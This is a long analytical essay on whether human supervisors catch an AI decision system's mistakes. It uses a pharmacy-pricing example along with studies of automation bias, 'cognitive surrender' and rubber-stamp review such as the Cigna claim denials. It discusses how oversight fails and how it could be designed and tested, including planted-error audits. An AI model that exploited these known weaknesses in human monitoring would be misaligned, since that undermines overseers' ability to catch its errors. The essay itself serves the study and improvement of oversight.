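The argument from answerability is that somebody should have to account for a decision that causes harm. A program can't do that, so a person should make the decision. In the debate about weapons, this is known as the responsibility problem, the worry that nobody will be connected closely enough with the harm to answer for it.

Eggert replies that people have at least two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. They may want to punish someone, which requires a culpable person, or to compensate the victims, which does not. States, for example, pay reparations for wrongs whose perpetrators are dead. Similarly, the chain could compensate customers harmed by a misleading dosage label without first establishing which employee was to blame. If the aim is to help the victims, keeping a person in charge is less important than it seems.

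A person doesn't have to be present at each decision either. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can use systems that attack without human input at the time and still keep clear lines of responsibility, if people limit the targets and operations beforehand. The director's rule about basic medicines would be a business version of this. If the system harms customers while following his rule, people can ask him why he set the limit at 50. A customer might well prefer to question him rather than the category manager, because he can change the rule.

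Eggert does think that human control can help with responsibility in one way. If a person could and should have stopped a harmful act, that person is responsible for wrongly failing to intervene. But this works only if somebody has worked out when the person should intervene, and if intervention is really possible. The category manager meets neither condition if nobody has told her which losses are unacceptable and she has no sales figures by income. People can then blame her because she signed off on the decision, but she can't give reasons for it.

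Making intervention possible can also remove much of the benefit a company wanted from the system. If software changes 5,000 prices every night, a person would need 83 hours to spend one minute on each. The company must either slow the software down or accept that people control the limits and not the individual prices. Eggert sees the same conflict with weapons, where speed is one of the main attractions.

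Greater accuracy makes this argument less urgent, because the company has fewer unexpected harms to answer for. The argument still applies, though, because a company can also do harm that it predicted correctly.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Even a company that trusts its system will sometimes need people who can tell that it has gone wrong. Those people get no practice if the system makes every decision, so the company should leave some decisions to them.

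Approving recommendations may not give managers practice in forecasting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists loss of skill, weaker awareness of the situation and overreliance on the system among the possible effects of automation when humans still make the final decision. A manager who approves 200 recommendations a year could lose the ability to make a forecast despite having the final say on each one.

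She could practise without having the final say. Before opening the system's file, she could write down how many buyers she expects to lose and why, then compare both forecasts with the sales figures. This would take perhaps half an hour, and the company could still use whichever forecast had the better record. So the argument about skill is a good reason to keep people working on decisions, but not to let them overrule a better forecaster.

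It is also unclear which skills are worth keeping. Experience made little difference in the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, so a company may lose nothing valuable if its managers get worse at guessing sales. It would lose more if nobody remembered how to run a back-test, which customers the data leave out, or whom to phone in a poor district. Unlike the other four arguments, the one about losing skills may get stronger as the system improves, because a more accurate system fails less often and people have fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like.

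A company's managers can also lose the habit of asking what they want the company to be. Ji uses the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit's term "drifting" for entering a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. Ji warns that AI can weaken the ability of people and groups to make a choice while leaving them with the appearance of one. The pharmacy chain would be drifting if it lost many of its poor customers through a series of price rises, each sensible by itself. Its managers might have been happy for it to become a shop for richer people, but nobody there would have decided that it should.

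### Decisions about products and decisions about people

*Personal Data as a Human Right* calls for human review of decisions about credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services, and for the people affected to be able to understand and challenge automated decisions. Each of these decisions is about a particular person, who may lose a job or a loan. That person has a strong claim to an explanation from someone who can reconsider the case, and usually knows relevant facts that the institution doesn't.

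A product decision doesn't single out any customer. The more a product matters to customers, the stronger their claim to an explanation and their complaint about not being consulted. Even for a basic medicine, the chain could meet that claim by publishing its reasons and listening to the replies, without holding 10,000 separate reviews.

The arguments about interests and answerability apply to both kinds of decision. The argument about interests may matter more for products, because one choice can affect thousands of people who never learn that anyone made it. The value of having a person notice errors depends less on the kind of decision than on whether the company has a record of the system's past forecasts.

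Most of the evidence that formulas beat experts comes from repeated predictions about individuals, such as patients, students and prisoners, where researchers could check thousands of outcomes. The evidence for trusting a formula is therefore strongest in decisions about individuals, who also have the strongest claim to an answer from a person. A company can meet that claim and keep the formula's accuracy by using the formula to predict and having a person explain the decision and hear appeals, provided that person overrides the formula only when a fact it leaves out clearly makes its prediction wrong. For rare strategic decisions, there is hardly any evidence that a system predicts better than managers, so managers often don't face the question of whether to defer to a better forecaster.

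A company can also turn a product decision into a decision about individuals without noticing. Suppose the chain drops the $2 packet but sends discount coupons to the 220 poor customers whose digital twins stopped buying. The manager has decided who gets help, and a woman who receives no coupon can fairly ask why her neighbour did. The forecast may be right about the total of 220 but wrong about her. She should be able to phone someone at the chain who can listen to her and send her a coupon.

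## Do human supervisors catch the system's mistakes?

Suppose the pharmacy chain's system makes 100 recommendations in a year, and 10 of them are wrong. The category manager reviews all 100 and corrects 4 of the wrong ones, but she also overturns 5% of the 90 good ones, or 4.5 on average. The chain ends up with 90 + 4 − 4.5 = 89.5 right decisions, compared with 90 if she hadn't reviewed them.

To break even, she would have to catch 4.5 of the 10 errors, or 45%. More generally, if a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong and the supervisor overturns a share *f* of the good ones, she improves the results only if the share of errors she catches, *c*, satisfies

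*c* > *f*(1 − *e*) / *e*.

As the system improves, the supervisor must catch a rapidly growing share of its mistakes. If 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong, she must catch more than 95% of the mistakes to raise the total. If only 4 are wrong, she lowers the total even if she catches all 4, because she also overturns 4.8 good recommendations.

The example assumes that she correctly fixes every error she catches, but a manager may see that a forecast is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. If a quarter of her corrections are wrong, the break-even catch rate rises from 45% to 60%. The example also counts all mistakes equally. If following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as overturning a good one, the break-even rate instead falls from 45% to 22.5%.

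The chain would struggle to tell which side of the line she is on. Even if it later learned exactly which 10 recommendations had been wrong, catching 4 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that check computer code, describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The category manager makes an error of commission if she reads that 3% of poor customers will leave and wrongly believes it. She makes an error of omission if she never thinks about poor customers because the file contains no warning about them. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since nothing in the file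 prompts her to look.

One cause of both is that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. If a proper check takes three hours and one recommendation in ten is wrong, the manager needs 30 hours of checking, on average, for each error she could find. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

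People who can't check everything look for signs of quality instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who supervised AI agents assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A forecast with a decimal place and a tidy chart might reassure a manager in the same way.

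Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Without the system's forecast, the manager might have guessed that 8% of poor customers would leave. After reading the forecast of 3%, she thinks it over and settles on 4%. She feels that she has used her own judgement, but her estimate is much further from the true figure of 11% than her own guess would have been.

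A run of correct outputs also leads people to trust a system more than they should. A system that is wrong one time in ten still has a 35% chance of getting its first ten recommendations right. A manager who checks those ten, finds no mistakes and stops checking has learned little about the eleventh. Seeing mistakes can have the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants abandoned a model after watching it make mistakes. So a supervisor's trust may depend more on the last few results than on the system's overall record.

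Finally, disagreeing with the system is socially harder than agreeing with it. A manager who approves the painkiller switch is agreeing with the system, the analyst who ran it and the director who wants the money. If she rejects it, she has to justify herself to the analyst and the director. If the RealPage complaint is right, property managers had to justify each rejection in writing, which made disagreeing even harder.

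### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt an AI's wrong answers. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. The researchers gave 238 of them optional access to GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

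The third experiment tested whether 450 people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
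| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot, rewards and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with rewards and feedback, people solved far fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting the AI's answer instead of reasoning for oneself. The name is a little harsh, because participants didn't know that the researchers had made the chatbot fail about half the time, and trusting it did them no harm on average. In the first experiment, the two AI columns average about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. For a supervisor, though, the second AI column matters most, because her job is to help when the system is wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident,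 rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Suppose the category manager behaved like the participants who had rewards and feedback, who also rejected 7.8% of the chatbot's correct answers. She would catch 4.2 of the 10 wrong recommendations and overturn 7 of the 90 good ones, leaving the chain with about 87 right decisions instead of 90. With the rates of the participants who had no rewards or feedback, it would have about 81. These estimates are rough, since a manager who knows that nine recommendations in ten are right would presumably reject fewer of them.

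The experiments also show that people who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one. Across all the experiments, when people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. About a quarter of the rejections therefore led to another wrong answer. When participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, that share was more than two-thirds, although some of them may have run out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

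People were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. Shaw's explanation for the effect, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), is that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its expertise.

### Executives, recruiters and bankers

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment with more than 300 managers and executives, rather than puzzle-solvers paid a few cents. They looked at a chart of the chip maker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and each privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to discuss the shares in small groups and the other half to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then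 made a second forecast.

Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the other group's second forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

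The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks because all the participants forecast the same share over the same month. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the extra $5.11 would have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts the more accurate ones. The finding that they became more optimistic is stronger and fits other research. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts are too optimistic and assume share-price trends will continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. No group in the executives' experiment both used ChatGPT and talked to colleagues, so the experiment did not test whether a discussion would have corrected the chatbot's optimism.

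Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested supervision more directly by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some participants used an AI designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission body, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. Changing the system did help, since the fair AI reduced gender bias.

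Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one case at a time. If an AI rejects 30 of 100 qualified foreign applicants and 20 of 100 equally qualified locals, each rejection may look reasonable, and only the totals reveal the bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes checking single outputs as they appear from monitoring the system's results over days or weeks. The painkiller forecast has the same problem. A loss of 3% is plausible for one product, but forecasts for twenty products might show a pattern of lost customers in poor districts.

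An older experiment suggests that people may supervise a better system less well. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, had professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with a worse one. The European professionals, by contrast, didn't treat the better and worse systems differently. But Dell'Acqua's AIs differed in accuracy, which recruiters may notice more easily than fairness.

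### When people and AI do better together

In their 2024 review of people working with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found performance losses mainly in tasks where people had to decide between options. Results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image. Approving recommendations is a decision task. But the review reports averages, and several studies from 2026 show that people can work well with AI even on decisions.

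In one of these, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court had ruled against someone who hadn't responded to a claim. They checked each legal requirement, with or without an AI's recommendation. Assisted reviewers generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some incorrect recommendations where unassisted reviewers would have got the answer right, but the correct recommendations helped them more than the incorrect ones hurt.

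A review like this probably suits supervision because each requirement is a narrow question that a person can check. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that supports this. Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. The category manager could easily check whether a shop has closed, but checking whether 220 poor customers will stop buying is about as hard as making the forecast.

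It may also help if people have their own answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI's help let it mislead them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. They were slightly too cautious, and missed 3.9% of the chances to improve with correct advice. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the teams then rejected correct advice 64.5% of the time. A manager who asks a second chatbot about a forecast she already likes could easily end up in this position. The teams that were best at answering questions weren't the best at using AI, and one strong team ignored too much good advice. So a manager who knows pharmacies well may not know when to trust the simulation.

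Hiding an AI's answers to protect people from its mistakes can also deprive them of good advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One method, called top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and made no significant difference on the others. The researchers interpret this gap as overreliance, but the help was still worth having, since it didn't significantly lower accuracy even where the AI was wrong. Another method divided each question into smaller tasks and didn't show people the AI's answers directly. It avoided the gap, but on the questions the AI got right, people scored 25.1 points lower than with top-2 assistance, or about 8 points lower than with no help.

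AI may also help groups make forecasts. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports that small groups discussing sports fixtures made better forecasts when AI agents joined them. This evidence covers only questions about a choice between two teams. In a survey afterwards, 89% of respondents thought that business teams would want such agents. That figure shows how much people liked the agents, but it is not good evidence of better forecasts, because the ChatGPT users in the executives' experiment also became more confident even though their forecasts got worse.

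### Should policies rely on human oversight?

In 2022 Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, published an influential critique of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that, according to the evidence, people generally can't do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the promise of a human check does harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He thought agencies should have to show that oversight works before relying on it.

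Walter (2023) made a similar argument about the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. He objected that it didn't consider human error in supervision, and argued that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that use. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about designing good oversight, but they share Green's worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

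Later experiments support some of this. The European professionals supervising a discriminatory AI did no better than Green would have predicted. But the court reviewers caught most mistakes, so the claim that people can't supervise AI is too strong. Whether they can depends on the task, which is a good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence. Before counting its managers' approval as a safeguard, a company could measure how often they catch errors.

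### Choices without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments used questions with a known right answer, such as the solution to a puzzle or the price of a share at the end of the month, because the researchers needed one to count the errors. The painkiller decision has no known right answer, because the chain sees only the results of the option it chooses.

It is hard to say whether business decisions would produce more or less overreliance than puzzles. A manager knows her trade, can telephone a pharmacist, and usually has more time and more at stake than the 30 seconds and 20 cents in the puzzle experiments. However, the participants who were best at rejecting wrong answers learned immediately whether each answer was right, and a manager who approves entry into a foreign market gets no such feedback. The percentages from the puzzle experiments therefore shouldn't be used to predict how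 often she will go wrong. The tendency to follow confident advice probably carries over, since it also appeared among executives and bankers.

Cristofaro (2026), one of the few studies close to a product decision, asked 252 professionals to evaluate scenarios about new products, with no, moderate or heavy use of generative AI. Moderate use strengthened the connection between managers' foresight and innovative behaviour by getting them to think harder about the task, but the benefit did not keep growing with heavier use. This is encouraging for companies that use AI as one source of ideas among several. However, the study measured how innovatively people behaved, which does not show whether their products would sell.

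The manager may not know what she is overlooking in the largest decisions. Ji warns that a score or probability can make a future look more settled than it is, because some choices change the values people later use to judge them. So even if the chain's future managers are happy to run a shop for richer customers, that won't show that today's manager was right to approve the change.

The override calculation also requires someone to decide which recommendations are good. If the manager rejects the painkiller switch for the sake of the 220 poor customers, a researcher who scored her decisions by profit would count the switch among the 4.5 good recommendations she wrongly overturned.

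## What makes supervision more than a signature?

In many American states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal records that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system let them do this without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test in a letter signed by a doctor who had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

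At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full working time of almost 80 doctors for those two months. A company that promises human review of every decision should be able to show that it employs enough people to do it.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the company is contesting their claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, though he allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A court filing of August 2026, the *Joint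 Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lists two remaining plaintiffs and a trial date of 30 November 2027. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were unlawful.

If the allegations are true, Cigna involved a person in every denial, and it made no difference. The category manager at the pharmacy chain had three hours instead of 1.2 seconds, but no better chance of finding the error in the painkiller forecast.

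### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a test of "meaningful human control" in 2018, during the debate about autonomous weapons. The test covers the whole decision-making system, including the people and the organisation as well as the software, and has two conditions. The system must *track* the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts that matter to them, changed. Its results must also *trace* back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

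A system can give right answers without using the right information. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The painkiller forecast has the same fault. The system forecast that 3% of poor customers would leave, although they were much more sensitive to price than anyone else. It would also have forecast 3% if they had been no more sensitive.

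The recommendation did respond to one human reason, the director's wish for higher margins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still serve bad ends, so somebody must first decide whose reasons are relevant. If a poor customer's need for cheap pain relief is among them, the chain's system fails the tracking condition. Even a manager who wanted to protect those customers would have received the same file.

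The tracing condition fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding. The vendor's engineers may know that simulated customers are less reliable for poor people, but they assume the chain will check for this. The manager knows people will blame her if the switch goes badly, but she overestimates how reliable the forecast is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who don't.

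Van den Hoven earlier argued that a pilot should check before flying whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The people who design the cockpit must not make this check unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, the manager should have asked when she took the job whether she would see sales figures broken down by customers' income. A vendor makes her check much harder if it keeps secret how accurate its simulated customers are for each income group.

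Neither condition requires a person to approve each recommendation. A director who understood the simulation and barred it from recommending that basic medicines be dropped might satisfy both without seeing the painkiller file.

### Four conditions for a supervisor

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a human supervisor can reliably reduce risks only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

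*Causal power* means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The category manager can refuse to sign, but her refusal is also a pseudo-option if the director would approve the switch himself the next morning. If he would accept her refusal but hold it against her, refusing is a real option, though an unattractive one.

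*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the risk and about what would reduce it. The manager lacked this. She didn't know that poor customers were in more danger than others, and she couldn't have learned it from the file, however long she studied it.

The manager probably has *self-control*, meaning she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, since she had only one file and an afternoon to review it. This condition fails when a supervisor is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. A doctor who rejects 60,000 claims in a month signs nearly 3,000 every working day.

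It is doubtful whether the category manager has *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues warn about people with conflicting roles, such as a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the selection. The category manager has a similar conflict, because she has to run a profitable range of painkillers and protect customers from harm caused by how she runs it.

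Sterz and colleagues summarise effective supervision as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, the manager's lack of necessary knowledge makes her both an ineffective supervisor and less responsible for the result. This is awkward if the company could have told her more and chose not to, although Sterz and colleagues allow that the company can share the responsibility.

The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash than those who had a choice.

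### Judging before looking

The manager would stay in practice if she wrote down her own forecast before opening the system's file, and this may also protect her against anchoring. If she writes that 8% of poor customers will leave and then reads the system's forecast of 3%, she has to explain a difference of 100 people, which is a good reason to telephone a pharmacist.

Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people then like the system less. The quiz teams described earlier, who started with their own answers, were also seldom misled when those answers were right. But this measure can only bring out what the manager already knows. If she has never thought about poor customers, she may write down 3% herself, and the agreement will reassure her for no good reason.

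### Showing uncertainty

A company can also show how uncertain the forecast is, but the easiest way of calculating this would have made the manager's position worse. The chain simulated 2,000 poor customers, of whom 3% said they would stop buying. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points,

so the file would have shown a range of about 2.3 to 3.7%. The true figure was 11%. The range shows how much the answer would vary if the chain simulated another 2,000 customers in the same way, and not how far simulated customers differ from real ones. A useful range has to come from past errors. If back-tests in poor districts had shown forecasts that were between 1 and 9 points too low, the file should have given a range of 4 to 12%.

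It also helps to show the manager the simulated customers who disagreed with the majority. Sixty of the poor customers in the simulation said they would stop buying. If one of them explained that the next pharmacy was an hour away, the manager could find out how many real customers were in the same position. She shouldn't treat the number of objections as a measure of anything, because simulated customers resemble one another too much.

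Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method called conformal prediction, in which the software offers a set of answers instead of one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the right answer, for example 95% of the time. If the set holds a single answer, the software acts on it, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people and software together decided more accurately this way. The method might suit the chain's tests of packages for cough sweets, where the manager would choose only when the software couldn't narrow ten packages down to one. But it needs many similar past cases with known results, so it can't help much with a decision to drop every cheap medicine.

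Simpler aids, such as confidence scores and training, sometimes help people supervise a system, but Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits are inconsistent.

### Asking the customers with most to lose

The manager still needs facts from outside the simulation. The chain could require a back-test for the group with the most to lose before any recommendation reaches her. Someone would then have to name that group, and in the painkiller case that alone might have changed the decision.

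If the chain has no suitable past price rise to test against, it can try the $4 painkiller in a few shops first and keep the $2 packet everywhere else. Suppose the trial shops have 200 poor customers who buy the cheap packet. If the forecast is right, about 6 of them will stop buying, and if the true rate is 11%, about 22 will. The chain could decide in advance to end the trial when the twelfth customer stops buying. The table shows how well such a rule would work for trials of two sizes, assuming customers decide independently.

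| Poor customers in the trial | End the trial when this many stop | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 3%) | Chance of catching the error (true rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 2% | over 99% |
| 50 | 5 | 2% | 66% |

With 200 customers, the chain would almost certainly discover the error, after 12 poor customers had stopped buying instead of 220. It would have to watch similar shops that kept the $2 packet, in case customers were leaving for another reason, such as a supermarket's special offer.

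The limit on lost customers has to be set before the trial starts. A director who sees that 15 customers have left can say it was a bad month, but that is harder if he has already signed a limit of 12. The chain can check the count every day without causing more false alarms, because the count can only go up.

Even if the trial confirms the forecast, the chain will still have to decide whether it is willing to lose 60 poor customers.

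### Making it safe to disagree

A supervisor may follow a recommendation she knows is wrong because she fears the consequences of disagreeing. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American health insurers, describes a lawsuit about an algorithm that forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to the article, internal documents of naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the algorithm, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If this account is right, staff had hardly any power in practice to override the forecast.

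Paperwork can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain a decision may make people more attentive, but people who must file a report after each override may accept a bad recommendation if they doubt they can justify rejecting it. RealPage allegedly asked property managers for written reasons only when they rejected a rent. The pharmacy chain could ask the manager for the same two-sentence explanation whether she approves or rejects a recommendation. Approval would then take slightly longer, but the extra time would probably be useful.

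The chain could also divide her conflicting roles between two people. She would keep managing the range, while a pharmacist whose pay doesn't depend on the margin would have the power to delay any change to a basic medicine. The pharmacist would then have fitting intentions as well as causal power, but would still need the sales figures by income.

### What an override rate can show

Companies can easily count how often a supervisor overrides the system's recommendations, but the count alone is weak evidence of how well she supervises. If she overrides 8 recommendations in 100, she may have caught 8 of the 10 wrong ones or rejected 8 good ones. A rate of zero looks suspicious, especially when each review takes seconds, but it would be the right rate if every recommendation were sound.

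The chain can learn more by planting errors. An analyst takes 20 old price changes whose results are known, gives them false forecasts and mixes them with the manager's genuine files. If she catches 15, her true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between about 51 and 91%. The chain can compare this range with the rate she needs to do more good than harm. It can also plant sound forecasts to see how many she rejects. The exercise may improve her work too. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with a system's mistakes can make people better at spotting them later.

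Appeals are another source of evidence. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the company can't assume that 90% of all its denials were wrong. But a reversal rate that high is a good reason to re-examine a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed. The pharmacy's customers have no appeal procedure, so the nearest equivalent is for the chain to call people who have stopped buying.

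### The work of supervising

Supervision also has to be a job that somebody can do for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with the students or with one another, and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

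The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. But the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give supervisors a sense of impact if they never see what happens after they intervene. Eight tutors are too few to prove much about managers, but the category manager could easily have the same complaint. If she blocks a switch and never hears about it again, she has little reason to work as hard on the next recommendation.

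However, a pleasant task isn't necessarily an effective one. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, where experts checked an AI's marking of exam answers, participants preferred several approaches over checking everything: learning the AI's weaknesses and looking for marks it had wrongly awarded, concentrating on borderline cases, and picking the answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two might well catch more errors, but there is no reason to expect the third to do so.

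Faas and colleagues also distinguish between a person whose contribution is needed to produce a result and a person who can correct that result. They write that a gate passed routinely "supplies no oversight at all". By that standard, the procedure alleged at Cigna was not oversight, because the doctors' signatures were required but corrected nothing.

One person can't do all of this work. Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three layers. In the pharmacy chain, the category manager would examine single recommendations. An analyst would compare a whole quarter's forecasts with sales in rich and poor districts and have the authority to make the vendor recalibrate the simulation. A compliance officer would enforce the rules and the vendor's contract, for instance by barring the chain from using a simulation that arrived without its back-test. Gaube and colleagues would judge the arrangement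 by whether it made harm rarer and less severe, which a count of completed reviews can't show.

### Oversight as reassurance

Some researchers think talk of human oversight does harm. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when companies and commentators mention a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without describing what the person does. They partly blame the metaphor, which has two meanings. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and doesn't normally expect you to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, the operator's instructions return to the machine and change what it does. A company can therefore describe someone who only receives reports as if she controlled the system.

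They recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. A careful company could answer with the results of its tests with planted errors and examples of recommendations its managers stopped. Cigna's accusers would say it could have offered only signatures.

Green demands evidence that oversight works, which would shift scrutiny from the individual supervisor to the institution that adopts the tool. The pharmacy chain would have to test its managers before buying the simulation. If they caught too few of the planted errors, the board couldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It would have to stop using the simulation for basic medicines, or not use it at all.

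This puts the burden on the people who can change the conditions. The category manager can't get sales figures by income or protect herself from the director on her own, but the board can do both for her. The argument is weaker for a company because Green was writing about government agencies, which courts and legislatures can hold accountable. A company's board would be reviewing its own purchase, and it wants the higher margin as much as the director does. Publishing the test results would help, as would having an outsider plant the errors.

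### What small firms can afford

For the large chain, the painkiller switch is worth $7,640 a month, or about $92,000 a year. If a proper trial and back-test cost $3,000, they would take about 3% of the first year's gain. An independent pharmacy with 300 buyers would gain only about $2,750 a year from the same switch, so the same checks would cost more than the switch could earn in the first year.

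The small pharmacy would also learn less for its money. If 60 of its 300 buyers were poor and 50 of them took part in a trial, the rule in the table would miss the error about a third of the time. The pharmacy has nobody to act as analyst or compliance officer, and if the owner is also the supervisor, she can't separate her interest in profit from her duty to her customers.

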